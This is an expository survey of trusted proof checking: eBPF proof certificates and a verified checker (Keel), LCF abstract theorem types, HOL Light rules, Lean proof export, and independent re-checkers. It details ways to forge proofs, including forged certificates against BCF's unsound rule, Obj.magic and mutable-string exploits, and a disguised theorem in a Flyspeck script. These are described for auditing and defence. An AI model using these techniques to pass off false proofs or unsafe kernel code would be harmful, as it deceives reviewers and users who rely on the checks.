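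*VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) requires more work from the programmer, who writes assertions in the C source code. A tool in user space proves the assertions, and a special compiler translates the code, assertions and proofs into bytecode. A small checker in the kernel then goes through the bytecode and checks the proofs again, so safety doesn't depend on the compiler or the user-space tool. VEP can prove both that a program is safe and what it computes, but for complex programs people still have to supply annotations such as loop invariants. The proofs are also long for what they establish. In one example from the paper, the solver needs 138 lines to show that adding 1 to a whole number from 0 to 99 gives a number from 0 to 100.

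None of these designs has become the standard. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), a proposal for a Linux developers' conference in October 2026, describes another. Its certificates contain loop invariants, and its checker accepts only a fixed set of steps designed for eBPF. The prototype handles part of eBPF. Fink sees the safety policy as a central problem, because it has to cover every kernel function a program may call and eBPF keeps adding new ones.

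BCF avoids much of this difficulty. Each of its proofs establishes one arithmetic fact, so the checker needs no description of eBPF. But the trusted computing base still includes the whole existing verifier, and now also the checker.

### Thirteen bugs in BCF's checker

Cai and colleagues set out to write a formal description of BCF's checker and found 13 bugs in it.

| Class | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
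| Unchecked steps | 1 | The checker accepts any equation that certain steps supply |
| Unsound rules | 6 | Rules for the XOR operation ignore some of the operands |
| Missing checks | 4 | Rules meant for true-or-false formulas also accept numbers |
| Memory errors | 2 | The checker writes past the end of an array |

The unchecked steps made up 7.2% of all proof steps for the 361 compiled files that Cai and colleagues examined from BCF's evaluation. The 33-step refutation for the stack-trace program contains one. A solver that works correctly supplies correct equations, so the missing check did not change the results. Sun had run the checker on proofs from cvc5 with tools that detect memory errors, and found no such errors. Tests like these show that the checker accepts good proofs, but they can easily miss a bug that only a bad proof would trigger.

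Sun had argued that the checker would be easier to maintain than the verifier because its 50 rules are independent, so a developer can understand each one without the others. That is a real advantage for anyone reading the code, but it doesn't limit the damage from a bad rule. One of the six unsound rules shows why. It replaces a comparison of two products,

y·a < x·a,

with a formula that contains no multiplication, which solvers find hard:

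(y ≠ x) ∧ (a ≠ 0) ∧ (y < x ⇔ a > 0).

The sign ⇔ means that both sides are true or both are false. The rule is correct for ordinary whole numbers because multiplying by a positive number keeps the order of x and y, multiplying by a negative number reverses it, and the products are equal if a is 0 or x equals y.

Machine numbers have a fixed width. Signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, and a result that is too large wraps around to the negative end. Take y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2:

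- The product 64·2 should be 128, which does not fit in 8 bits and wraps to −128. The other product is 0. Since −128 < 0, the comparison of products is true.
- In the replacement, 64 < 0 is false and 2 > 0 is true, so the part with ⇔ is false, and so is the whole formula.

The rule therefore equates a true formula with a false one. A certificate refutes φ by deriving False from it. A checker that accepts "true equals false" lets a certificate derive False without using φ, so it can accept a refutation of any formula, including one for a check that actually fails. Cai and colleagues confirmed that forged certificates work against a kernel that uses BCF's checker.

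The multiplication in the rule must use at least w + v bits, because the product of a w-bit number and a v-bit number can need that many. With 16 bits, the product in the example is 128, and both formulas are correctly false. BCF's version lacked this condition, which Cai and colleagues noticed when their attempt to prove the rule sound in Lean failed.

People reasoning by hand can easily forget about wrapping. In the discussion of the patches, Sun argued that one path was impossible because a byte b with b − 4 ≥ 2 must be at least 6. But the program used unsigned 32-bit arithmetic, in which 0 − 4 wraps to 4,294,967,292. So b = 0 also passes the test, and it is the value that leads down that path.

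### A checker with a proof of its own

Keel is a replacement for BCF's checker that accepts the same certificates. Cai and colleagues built it in two layers so that they could prove the logic correct without reasoning about memory management.

The upper layer is a checker written as a Lean program, with no pointers or memory limits. Its soundness proof shows that every conclusion the checker records while working through a certificate is true for all values of the variables that make φ true. This clearly holds for the step that introduces φ as an assumption. For each of the other 49 rules, Cai and colleagues proved that if the premises have this property, so does the conclusion. By induction, every recorded conclusion has it. The checker accepts a certificate only if the last conclusion is False. Since False is never true, no values can make φ true if the certificate is accepted.

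One of the 50 rules applies equations from a table, such as "x > y may be replaced by y < x". Keel stores each equation as data, with a left side, a right side and, where necessary, a condition like the one on width. A single routine inserts the actual terms, checks their types and widths, and confirms the condition. Cai and colleagues proved that this routine is sound if all the entries are, and then proved each of the 164 entries sound separately. A developer who adds an equation therefore has to prove only that equation. To test this, Cai and colleagues added 13 equations that BCF lacked, which took 633 lines of Lean and no changes to the C functions.

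The lower layer is in C, because the Linux kernel cannot include the runtime system that Lean programs need. Cai and colleagues wrote its roughly 6,600 lines in EmbC, a small part of C whose meaning they defined in Lean. Like Necula and Lee's abstract machine, EmbC has no next step when a program does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. A proof shows that Keel never gets stuck in this way, even if the kernel refuses a request for memory.

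A refinement proof shows that the C code accepts a certificate only if the Lean checker would. The C code may still reject a valid certificate, for instance when memory runs out, but this does not let unsafe programs through.

A checker inside the kernel also has to withstand certificates designed to exhaust the machine. A short certificate can refer to the same term many times, and a naive checker could then take exponential time. Keel starts with one budget for work and one for memory, each proportional to the size of the input. Before any operation whose use of work or memory depends on the input, it subtracts the amount needed, and it rejects the certificate if the budget is too small. This made the time bound easier to prove, because the proof doesn't have to show, as it normally would, that data structures like hash tables perform well. A hash table that performs badly uses up the budget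 sooner.

The refinement proof is 52,398 lines long, and the proof of the time and memory bounds is 12,863 lines. Together they have about ten lines of proof for every line of C.

### Test results and what remains trusted

Cai and colleagues compared Keel with BCF's checker on the 1,588 compiled files in BCF's collection, which come from projects such as Calico, Cilium and Inspektor Gadget. With either checker, the kernel loaded the same 1,226 files and rejected the other 362. Of 1,891 separate certificates, both checkers accepted 1,522, and Keel accepted another 16 valid ones that BCF's checker rejected. They also tested Keel on 64 million certificates made by randomly changing existing ones, and it did not crash, hang or leak memory on any of them.

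Keel was also faster. Most certificates are small and take 12 to 13 microseconds with either checker, but on the slowest 1.4%, Keel took a median of 55 microseconds and BCF's checker took 110. The main reason is that Keel stores each term only once, so it can check whether two terms are equal by comparing two numbers. Keel uses more memory, 13 kilobytes for the median certificate compared with 10 for BCF's checker.

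Keel has more C code than the checker it replaces, but users no longer have to trust that code directly. They must trust the definitions of machine arithmetic and EmbC, the description of the kernel functions that Keel calls, the C compiler, and a 268-line program that prints the EmbC code as ordinary C. Cai and colleagues also list the eBPF verifier, which is far larger than the printing program. They omit Lean's proof kernel, although all of these theorems depend on it.

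A correct refutation does not help if the verifier builds the wrong formula or miscalculates a range elsewhere in the program. Shachnai and colleagues describe a separate tool, Agni, that checks the verifier's range calculations and has led to corrections. Agni now runs as part of the verifier's automated tests.

Cai and colleagues chose Keel's design and the theorems to prove, and used two AI tools, Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, for much of the rest. The tools helped write both layers and their proofs, and compared BCF's code with the formal description to look for bugs. Cai and colleagues confirmed each bug by other means, such as a failed proof or a certificate that triggered it. They rely on Lean rather than the AI tools for the correctness of the proofs.

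The tools also helped to write EmbC and the printing program, both of which users have to trust. EmbC is also backed by a Lean proof that its programs behave as they would under Clight, an established formal definition of a large part of C. The printing program has no such proof, so someone has to read its 268 lines.

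## How an abstract theorem type blocks forged proofs

In proof-carrying code, the host receives the proof as data and runs none of the producer's code until it has finished checking the proof. In many proof assistants, by contrast, users write programs that search for proofs, and these programs run in the same memory as the proof kernel. The LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised in the 1970s, uses a programming language's type system to stop such programs from forging theorems.

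### Milner's problem

According to *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Stanford LCF stored every step of a proof, but dozens of researchers shared the computer it ran on, which could address little more than 1 megabyte. Users also could not easily extend its fixed set of proof commands.

Later proofs need only the statement of an earlier theorem, not its proof, so Milner's solution was to keep the statements and discard the proofs. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard, who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones. Such a system needs a way to tell a proved statement from one that somebody has merely typed in.

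Milner gave theorems their own abstract type in Edinburgh LCF, the successor to Stanford LCF. A program can store and pass around values of an abstract type, but it can create them only through a fixed set of functions. For theorems, these functions are the axioms and inference rules of the logic. Milner, Lockwood Morris and Malcolm Newey designed the programming language ML so that users could write their own proof commands while strict type checking protected the theorem type.

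### A complete toy proof kernel

A logic with only one connective, "implies", is enough to show how this works. A theorem has the form H ⊢ B, which means that B follows from the assumptions in the list H. There are three rules:

- **Assume:** A ⊢ A holds for any formula A.
- **Discharge:** from H ⊢ B, infer A ⇒ B and remove A from the assumptions.
- **Modus ponens:** from H ⊢ A ⇒ B and K ⊢ A, infer B from the assumptions in H and K together.

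Here is the whole proof kernel in OCaml, a modern dialect of ML:

```
module type KERNEL = sig
  type formula = Atom of string | Imp of formula * formula
  type thm
  val assume    : formula -> thm
  val discharge : formula -> thm -> thm
  val mp        : thm -> thm -> thm
  val dest      : thm -> formula list * formula
end

module Kernel : KERNEL = struct
  type formula = Atom of string | Imp of formula * formula
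  type thm = Thm of formula list * formula

  let assume a = Thm ([a], a)

  let discharge a (Thm (hyps, b)) =
    Thm (List.filter (fun h -> h <> a) hyps, Imp (a, b))

  let mp (Thm (h1, c1)) (Thm (h2, c2)) =
    match c1 with
    | Imp (a, b) when a = c2 -> Thm (h1 @ h2, b)
    | _ -> failwith "mp: formulas do not match"

  let dest (Thm (hyps, c)) = (hyps, c)
end

open Kernel
```

The first block is the interface, which lists everything that other code may use. It names the type thm but does not define it. The second block defines a theorem as a list of assumptions and a conclusion, joined by the constructor Thm. The interface leaves out Thm, so only code inside the second block can use it. Other code can read a theorem's assumptions and conclusion with the function dest.

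A proof of A ⇒ A takes two calls:

```
let a  = Atom "A"
let t1 = assume a          (* A ⊢ A   *)
let t2 = discharge a t1    (* ⊢ A ⇒ A *)
```

The first call returns t1, a theorem with A as both assumption and conclusion. The second removes A from the assumptions and returns t2, whose conclusion is that A implies A. The program can then discard t1, because t2 contains no record of how it was derived.

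The number of calls depends on the logic. In *The LCF approach to proof* (2005), Harrison gives a kernel for full first-order logic with 17 kinds of axiom and two rules, but no assumptions. There the same theorem takes five calls:

1. (p ⇒ ((p ⇒ p) ⇒ p)) ⇒ ((p ⇒ (p ⇒ p)) ⇒ (p ⇒ p)), an axiom
2. p ⇒ ((p ⇒ p) ⇒ p), an axiom
3. (p ⇒ (p ⇒ p)) ⇒ (p ⇒ p), by modus ponens from lines 1 and 2
4. p ⇒ (p ⇒ p), an axiom
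5. p ⇒ p, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 4

Harrison puts the five calls into a function that takes any formula p and returns the theorem p ⇒ p. Users can then use it like another rule, although it is not part of the kernel and nobody has to trust it.

### Why every theorem value has a proof

The toy kernel keeps no proofs, but every value of type thm has one. The argument is an induction on the calls that a program has made. Before the first call no theorem values exist, so there is nothing to show. Now suppose that every value so far has a proof, and consider the next call:

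- If it is assume, the result A ⊢ A has a proof of one line.
- If it is discharge, its argument is an earlier value, which has a proof. One more line turns this into a proof of the result.
- If it is mp, both arguments have proofs. The function returns a theorem only if the first conclusion is an implication whose left side is the second conclusion, and in that case modus ponens allows the step.
- If it is dest, it returns no theorem.

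Every value of the theorem type still has a proof after a call to an inference rule. The manual of HOL, a descendant of Edinburgh LCF, describes its theorem type in *type thm* as "the inductive closure of the axioms" under the rules, which is the smallest collection that contains the axioms and everything the rules produce from its members.

The rules also have to preserve truth. In the toy logic, this means that whenever all the assumptions of a theorem are true, so is its conclusion. This is obvious for A ⊢ A. For discharge, suppose the remaining assumptions are true. If A is also true, then B is true by the earlier theorem, so A ⇒ B is true. If A is false, A ⇒ B is true anyway. For modus ponens, if the assumptions are true, then A ⇒ B and A are both true, so B is true. So no sequence of calls can produce ⊢ B for an atom B, because B could be false and there are no assumptions to rule that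 out.

### Four attempts at forgery

An attacker might first try to build ⊢ B directly by writing `Thm ([], Atom "B")`. This does not compile in OCaml because the constructor `Thm` is not available outside the kernel. Without the constructor, `([], Atom "B")` is an ordinary pair, and the compiler rejects any program that passes it to a function that takes a theorem.

The attacker could instead apply modus ponens to formulas that don't match, for instance to infer P from P ⇒ Q and Q. This attempt compiles, since both arguments are theorems. When it runs, mp compares P, the left side of the implication, with Q and stops with an error because they differ. The protection comes from the condition `when a = c2` in the kernel, not from the type system. If the kernel's author had forgotten that condition, the kernel would still have compiled. The abstract type lets only a few functions create theorems,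 but somebody still has to make sure that those functions are correct.

A faulty proof-search procedure is a more common danger than a deliberate attack. The following function is correct. It joins two theorems, A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C, into A ⇒ C:

```
let chain t1 t2 =
  match dest t1 with
  | (_, Imp (a, _)) -> discharge a (mp t2 (mp t1 (assume a)))
  | _ -> failwith "chain: not an implication"
```

If the programmer swaps t1 and t2 in the third line, mp tries to apply B ⇒ C to A, and the function stops with an error. If the programmer leaves out discharge, the function returns A ⊢ C. This is a valid theorem, but not the one the user wanted, and someone who looks only at the conclusion could mistake it for a proof of C. A faulty procedure can fail, run forever or return the wrong theorem, but it cannot return a false one.

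Finally, the attacker could prove something harmless, such as A ⇒ A, and then try to replace its conclusion. OCaml lets a program change part of a value only if its type declares that part mutable, and thm declares none. The attacker can use dest to take the theorem apart and combine the pieces with a new conclusion, but the result is again only a pair, not a thm. Hurd's *Structure mlibKernel*, another small kernel of this kind, also allows programs to take theorems apart, noting in its comments that "Destruction of theorems is fine".

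### Large tools on top of small rules

Nobody wants to write a long proof as a list of kernel calls. Edinburgh LCF introduced tactics, which work backwards from a goal. A tactic is a function that takes a goal and returns simpler subgoals, together with a validation, a second function that turns theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. Take the goal

(A ⇒ B) ⇒ ((B ⇒ C) ⇒ (A ⇒ C)).

One tactic moves the left side of an implication into the assumptions. Applying it three times leaves the goal C, with A ⇒ B, B ⇒ C and A as assumptions. A second tactic uses B ⇒ C to replace the goal C with B, and then A ⇒ B to replace B with A, which is an assumption. The kernel proves nothing until the validations run, in the opposite order to the tactics. They assume A, A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C, apply modus ponens twice to reach C, and discharge the three assumptions. These eight kernel calls produce the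 theorem.

A faulty tactic might replace the goal B with the subgoal A ⇒ B but omit the subgoal A. Paulson notes in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (2012) that such a tactic wastes the user's time but does not make the system unsound. After the user proves the subgoal, the validation fails or returns a theorem other than B.

The same protection covers much larger programs. HOL Light, a proof assistant by John Harrison, has a procedure, REAL_ARITH, that proves facts about real numbers, for example that |c − a| < e and |b| ≤ d imply |(a + b) − c| < d + e. The procedure fills several dozen pages of code, as Harrison explains in *HOL Light*, and a bug in it would produce an error message or perhaps a true but different theorem. The main text of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture used about 1.3 billion primitive steps, and programs like REAL_ARITH generated nearly all of them.

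Every inference step in the kernel takes time, so tool builders try to search for proofs outside it. In *The LCF Approach to Theorem Proving* (2001), Harrison recommends that a procedure search by any fast method and call the inference rules only for the proof it finds. This works well for linear arithmetic and propositional logic. Harrison expected more trouble with calculations on very large numbers and with some hardware-checking methods, where the work is computation rather than search.

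Harrison also describes a special-purpose tool from work on square roots in Intel's Itanium processor. A general argument proved the algorithm correct for most inputs, but the difficult ones had to be listed and checked individually. They are the solutions of equations such as 2²⁵m = k² − 7 in whole numbers. The tool reasons about odd and even numbers. Here k must be odd, so k = 2k′ + 1, and dividing by 2 gives

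2²⁴m = 2k′² + 2k′ − 3.

This equation has no solutions because its left side is even and its right side is odd. Other equations take more rounds and leave a list of cases. A bug in an ordinary program could leave a solution off the list, and nobody would check that input. Harrison's tool returns a theorem that every solution is on the list, so it cannot silently miss one.

### The rules and axioms of HOL Light

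HOL Light implements higher-order logic, in which variables can stand for functions as well as for numbers or truth values. A formula is simply an expression of type bool, and the kernel starts with one logical constant, equality. Its ten primitive rules are:

| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | any expression t | ⊢ t = t |
| TRANS | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u |
| MK_COMB | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ u = v | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s(u) = t(v), if the types fit |
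| ABS | Γ ⊢ s = t | Γ ⊢ (λx. s) = (λx. t), if x is not free in Γ |
| BETA | an expression (λx. t) x | ⊢ (λx. t) x = t |
| ASSUME | any formula p | p ⊢ p |
| EQ_MP | Γ ⊢ p = q and Δ ⊢ p | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ q |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | Γ ⊢ p and Δ ⊢ q | (Γ − {q}) ∪ (Δ − {p}) ⊢ p = q |
| INST | Γ ⊢ p | the same theorem with expressions in place of variables |
| INST_TYPE | Γ ⊢ p | the same theorem with types in place of type variables |

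Γ and Δ are sets of assumptions, and λx. t is the function that takes x to t. TRANS follows from the other rules, and Harrison included it only for speed.

The condition on ABS shows how much can depend on one line of the kernel. ASSUME gives x = 0 ⊢ x = 0. Without the condition, ABS would turn this into

x = 0 ⊢ (λx. x) = (λx. 0).

INST can now substitute 0 for x in the assumption. The assumption becomes 0 = 0, which is provable, so we can remove it. This leaves a theorem that the function that returns its argument equals the function that always returns 0. Applying both functions to 1 gives 1 = 0. In HOL Light's kernel source file, *fusion.ml* (2012), a single test for whether x appears in the assumptions prevents this.

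HOL Light defines "and", "implies", "for all" and the other connectives in terms of equality. For example, p ⇒ q means (p ∧ q) = p. Modus ponens is therefore a derived rule, implemented by a function outside the kernel. Given p ⇒ q and p, the function uses EQ_MP to get p ∧ q, then extracts q.

HOL Light adds three axioms. One makes λx. t x the same function as t. The axiom of choice provides an operator that picks an element with a given property whenever one exists, and the axiom of infinity guarantees that an infinite type exists. The rest of the system's mathematics, including the real numbers, comes from definitions.

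### Why new definitions need restrictions

A definition creates a theorem, c = t, without proof, so the kernel has to check that it cannot introduce a contradiction. The name c must be new. Otherwise a user could define c as true and then as false, and conclude that true = false. The expression t must also have no free variables. If the kernel accepted c = n with n free, a user could apply INST to replace n with 0 and then with 1, and conclude that 0 = c = 1.

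Another restriction is easier to overlook. A HOL Light theorem can contain type variables, which stand for any type. The manual page for HOL Light's *new_basic_definition* gives an example that the kernel refuses:

trivial ⇔ ∀x y : A. x = y

Suppose a definition sets the constant trivial equal to the statement that the type A has at most one element. This statement is true for a type with one element and false for bool, which has two. But trivial is a single truth value, with no A in its type. If the kernel accepted the definition, the type-instantiation rule INST_TYPE would give both trivial = true and trivial = false. HOL Light therefore requires every type variable on the right side of a definition to occur in the type of the constant.

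The first versions of HOL lacked this restriction. According to Gordon, the original rules for definitions seemed "obviously correct" until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed the problem. Andrew Pitts then proved on paper that the corrected rules could not introduce a contradiction. In *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues later gave a machine-checked proof for HOL Light's kernel.

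To define a new type, the user picks out part of an existing type by a property P and must first prove that something has this property, since every type in HOL has at least one element. The kernel then adds two functions, mk and dest, which convert between the old type and the new one, and two theorems:

- mk(dest a) = a
- P r ⇔ dest(mk r) = r

The theorem the user supplies must have no assumptions. Otherwise a forger could choose a P that nothing satisfies, obtain P x ⊢ P x from ASSUME, and define an empty type. Substituting dest a for r in the second theorem makes its right side true, by the first theorem, so P(dest a) would be true even though P is false of everything.

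### What the programming language has to guarantee

The induction argument assumes that programs create theorems only by calling the kernel, and it relies on OCaml to enforce this. OCaml must be type-safe, meaning that a program that passes the type checker never treats a value of one type as another. It must also offer no unchecked conversions between types, and the data inside a theorem must not change after the kernel creates it. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Mark Adams describes ways to break these conditions in HOL Light.

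The simplest uses Obj.magic, an OCaml function that returns its argument unchanged but lets the program treat the result as any type. A contributor to OCaml's forum, in *Memory representation guarantees and Obj.magic*, warns that anyone who uses it is "stepping outside of any guarantees provided by the language". In the toy kernel, a forgery takes one line:

```
let forged : thm = Obj.magic ([], Atom "B")
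```

A pair and a theorem have the same layout in memory, so every function in the kernel accepts this value as the theorem ⊢ B.

Another way around the kernel relied on strings. HOL Light stores the name of each constant as a string, and OCaml programs could once change the letters of a string in place. Adams used this to prove False in five lines of code, which work as follows:

1. Take HOL Light's theorem ⊢ T, where T means "true", and find the string that holds the name T.
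2. Change the letter in this string to F, so that the theorem becomes ⊢ F.
3. Type in a new F and use REFL to prove F = F. Apply EQ_MP to this and the altered theorem. EQ_MP finds that the names match and returns ⊢ F, with the new F as its conclusion.
4. Change the first string back to T.

Without step 3, step 4 would turn the forged theorem back into ⊢ T. At the end, every constant has its proper name again and HOL Light's list of axioms is unchanged, so nothing in the system's state reveals the forgery.

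OCaml has had an option to make strings immutable since 2014, and they have been immutable by default since version 4.06, according to OCaml's *All Releases*. HOL Light's installation guide says that Harrison prefers to use this option, but it also lists much older versions of OCaml that can run the system, and the attack should still work on those.

A compiler bug can break type safety even in a program that uses no dangerous function. *Pattern-matching on mutable values* (2024) presents a short program that crashed with a memory error on every version of OCaml released by then. The program changes part of a value while OCaml is still matching the value against several patterns, and the compiled code keeps using the results of tests made before the change. Such a bug could in principle give an attacker the same power as Obj.magic. OCaml 5.3.0 (2025) fixed this bug.

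Programs that load values from a file raise a similar problem, because OCaml's Marshal module turns bytes back into values without checking that they have the expected type. *Release of OCaml 5.4.1 and 4.14.3* (Angeletti, February 2026) announces versions that harden the module against malicious inputs.

An attacker can also deceive the user without touching the kernel. HOL Light runs inside an interactive OCaml session, where a proof script can define a second type called thm, with functions that accept any formula as a theorem. The real theorem type is unchanged, but anyone who then types the usual commands gets worthless theorems. Adams considers this almost unavoidable if users can extend the system in ML and the language has no way to protect important names.

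One response is to restrict what the generator may write. Users of the proof assistant Coq, which is also written in OCaml, normally write proofs in a separate tactic language without these features. According to Adams, Isabelle's implementation language, Standard ML, has neither mutable strings nor arbitrary conversions between types. *The Supervisionary proof-checking kernel* (2022) goes further by running the kernel like an operating system, with the processor's memory protection separating it from untrusted code. Untrusted code in any language can request inferences through system calls but cannot access the theorems in memory. Another response is to prove that the implementation language enforces its guarantees. *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* does this with CakeML for a clone of HOL Light.

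Most proof assistants also have official ways to create a theorem without a proof. HOL Light's new_axiom turns any formula into a theorem and adds it to a list that users can inspect. Isabelle accepts results from oracles, which are trusted external programs such as model checkers, and records which theorems depend on them. These features are less dangerous than Obj.magic if users check the records they leave.

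### HOL Zero and the auditing of untrusted proofs

People who build proof assistants have disagreed about how much this matters. In January 2012 Matthias Schmalz asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether any prover offered stronger guarantees than Isabelle/HOL. Paulson replied that he had never seen soundness bugs in a theorem prover spoil a piece of work, but had seen unrealistic models or incorrect axioms spoil many. Adams agreed that those were bigger worries, but expected companies to outsource proofs to contractors, some of whom would be tempted to exploit weaknesses. He compared the doubters to people in the 1970s and 1980s who dismissed the risk that computer users would exploit security flaws.

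Paulson's observation was about honest users. It says little about suppliers who look for such bugs.

*Introducing HOL Zero* (2010) presents a proof assistant that Adams built to check proofs from suppliers who might forge them. HOL Zero has little support for finding proofs and mainly checks those from other HOL systems. It is written in OCaml but copies strings wherever a user could otherwise change them. It also keeps complete lists of axioms and definitions, including type definitions, which HOL Light does not record. Adams offered $100 for each new flaw found in its logic or its display of formulas. As of 2016, the latest flaw dated from 2011, though a script could still overwrite trusted parts of the system.

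HOL Zero's display of formulas is unambiguous, whereas HOL Light's can mislead. HOL Light lets a program create a variable with any name, including "!y. y", where the exclamation mark means "for all". Adams used such a variable to prove a theorem that HOL Light prints as

?x. !y. y = x

A reader would take this to mean that some x equals every y, which is false for numbers. The actual theorem is only that some x equals the oddly named variable.

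Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture, was a realistic test of these ideas because it depended on proofs from outsiders. Its leader, Thomas Hales, divided the main text into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash reward for each. Around ten people contributed proofs. Hales reran their scripts and accepted any that proved the agreed statement without new axioms.

To show what could slip through, Adams altered one of the scripts so that it proved a false formula about angles, with a fourth power where the correct formula has a square. The project already contained a helper function named eval, which runs a piece of text as OCaml code and applies Obj.magic to the result. Adams added a harmless-looking definition:

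```
let x = Some(0, `x pow 4 = x pow 2`)
```

OCaml stores 0 the same way as an empty list, and Some the same way as HOL Light's constructor for theorems. So after a call to eval, this value passes for an assumption-free theorem that x⁴ = x². The script then used this "theorem" to rewrite the fourth power as a square and completed the proof. A reviewer would have had to notice the call among hundreds of thousands of lines, which also contain more than 30 unrelated uses of the name eval.

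Adams therefore recommends that auditors assume malicious intent and don't rely on reading the scripts. The audit has three stages:

1. Run the project in its original proof assistant and find the final theorem.
2. Record the primitive steps and replay them in a separate, trusted system, which never runs the supplier's code.
3. In the trusted system, examine the display settings, the axioms, the final theorem and every definition on which its statement depends.

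The altered script would fail at the second stage. The recording version of HOL Light stores theorems differently, so the disguised value no longer passes for a theorem. Even if it did, the trusted system would find no steps that prove x⁴ = x².

Adams tried the method on Flyspeck's main text. Recording took about 7 hours, twice as long as an ordinary run. HOL Zero replayed the steps in about 6 hours, and a stripped-down HOL Light did so in just over 30 minutes. Both replays produced the same final theorem, and the proof had added no axioms. Adams compared the formal statement of the conjecture with the informal one and checked the definition of a sphere packing, but left the other definitions and the project's large computer calculations for a full audit. He pointed out that he had worked on Flyspeck, so this was not an independent check.

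## Storing proofs and checking them again

Adams could replay the Flyspeck proof in a second system only because a special version of HOL Light had recorded every inference. An ordinary LCF-style prover discards its inferences. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq build a complete proof object for each theorem and can save it to a file. Anyone who distrusts the prover can then check the file with a different program.

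*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk as saying that a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, named after the creator of Automath, if a small independent program can check its proofs. The user writes a proof script, which may contain an instruction such as "simplify, then try arithmetic", whose effect depends on large search procedures. A separate proof object contains the steps that those procedures found, written in the basic rules of the logic, so a checker needs neither the script nor the procedures.

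### Checking a proof by checking its type

Lean's proof objects are called proof terms. As in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, checking a proof means checking a type, but Lean treats the statement itself as the type and its proofs as the values of that type. A proof of A → B, where the arrow means "implies", is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Here is a Lean proof of the theorem that took eight calls to the toy proof kernel:

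```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) : (A → B) → (B → C) → (A → C) :=
  fun (f : A → B) (g : B → C) (a : A) => g (f a)
```

The first line states the theorem for any three statements A, B and C. The second is the proof term, a function with three arguments. The checker works out the term's type from the inside:

1. The function f takes a value of type A, and a has type A, so f a has type B.
2. The function g takes a value of type B, so g (f a) has type C.
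3. A function that takes a and returns a value of type C has type A → C. Adding the arguments g and f in the same way gives (A → B) → (B → C) → (A → C).
4. This is the type in the first line, so the checker accepts the theorem.

Steps 1 and 2 are modus ponens, and step 3 discharges the assumptions. If a forger shortens the term to `g a`, step 2 fails, because `g` takes a proof of B, but `a` is a proof of A. A valid proof of some other statement fails at step 4.

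Step 4 often requires calculation. Lean defines addition by two equations, n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Its library states the second equation as a theorem and proves it with the rule that everything equals itself. That rule only proves statements of the form t = t, so the checker has to apply the definition to the left side and confirm that the result matches the right side. James Hanson reports in *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), a discussion among Lean users, that this one-line theorem takes 572 lines when Lean exports it. The exported file has a separate entry for every part of every expression and includes the definitions the theorem depends on.

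### From a script to a second checker

A Lean proof goes through five stages on its way to an independent checker:

1. Lean's elaborator reads the script, fills in what the author left out, runs the tactics and produces a proof term.
2. The proof kernel, which runs in the same process, checks the term and adds the theorem to the environment, a list of everything accepted so far.
3. Lean saves the environment in binary files with the ending .olean.
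4. A program called lean4export converts these files to text.
5. A second checker, in a process of its own, reads the text. It starts with an empty environment and checks each declaration before adding it.

Checking a proof doesn't require trusting the elaborator or the tactics that produced it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about writing proof checkers for Lean, gives the example of Aesop, a proof-search tool whose code contains a type definition that the proof kernel would reject. The definition is marked "unsafe", which allows Lean to run it but not to use it in a proof. The proofs that Aesop finds are still ordinary terms that any checker can validate.

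The user doesn't have to trust the exporter either. If it damages a proof, the check fails. If it exports a different theorem, the user can notice because the second checker prints the statements it accepts.

### Why the second checker needs its own process

Lean tactics are programs that can do anything an ordinary program can do. A hostile tactic can call a low-level function that adds a theorem to the environment without checking it, or change the environment directly in memory. These attacks can work even if the proof kernel is flawless, because the kernel shares that memory with the tactic.

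The tool lean4checker guards against the simpler attacks by reading the .olean files and rechecking every stored theorem with the proof kernel. But Lean loads an .olean file straight into memory and follows the pointers in it, so a forged file can attack the program that reads it. Exporting proofs as text avoids this risk because the text contains no pointers. A hostile tactic could also tamper with the machine while the proof compiles. The Lean Language Reference warns that after such a compromise "no further meaningful checks are possible", so the proof has to be compiled in a sandbox.

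The false Collatz disproof of July 2026 relied on metaprogramming, in which Lean code constructs terms and hands them directly to the proof kernel. Lean would have caught the bad term if it had been written in the usual input language, so some users proposed restricting metaprogramming. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, calls this misguided because the elaborator is untrusted, so soundness cannot depend on it to block bad terms. An attacker could also bypass the elaborator by writing an .olean file or modifying memory. He concludes that the proof kernel has to reject bad terms by itself, in its own process, and counts this separation among the main advantages of proof terms.

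A restriction might still help a competition that accepts only source text, since entrants could not supply .olean files. But the elaborator would have to enforce the restriction, which would add a very large program to the trusted computing base.

Isolation does not stop every attack. The release notes *Lean 4.33.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) list fixes for five soundness bugs in August 2026. Exploiting three of them required a malicious program in the same process. An attacker could also exploit the other two through exported proofs, so a recipient who checked the export with Lean's own proof kernel was still vulnerable and needed a checker with different code.

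### What each tool checks

Lean users can choose among several checks, depending on how much they trust a proof's author. In the table, "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

| Check | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Double check mark in the editor | The proof kernel accepted this proof | An imported theorem may contain "sorry" or depend on a false axiom |
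| List of axioms | The theorem depends only on the axioms shown | A tactic may have bypassed the proof kernel |
| lean4checker | The stored theorems pass a second time | The stored files may be malformed, or the statement may not mean what it seems to |
| comparator | The proof establishes the agreed statement from permitted axioms | The sandbox may leak, or all the checkers used may share a bug |
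| lake check | Everything in the exported project passes again | The project may prove something other than what the recipient wanted |

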